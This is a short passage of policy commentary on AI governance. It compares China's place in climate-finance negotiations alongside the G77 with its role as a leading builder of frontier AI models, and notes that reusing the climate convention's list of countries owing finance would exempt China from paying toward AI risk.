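China's position is more awkward because it negotiates alongside the G77, which wants developed countries to provide money and technology, but builds more frontier models than any country except the United States. The climate convention's list of countries that must provide finance leaves China out. If governments used the same list for AI, China would have no duty to pay, even though it is the second-largest contributor to AI risk.
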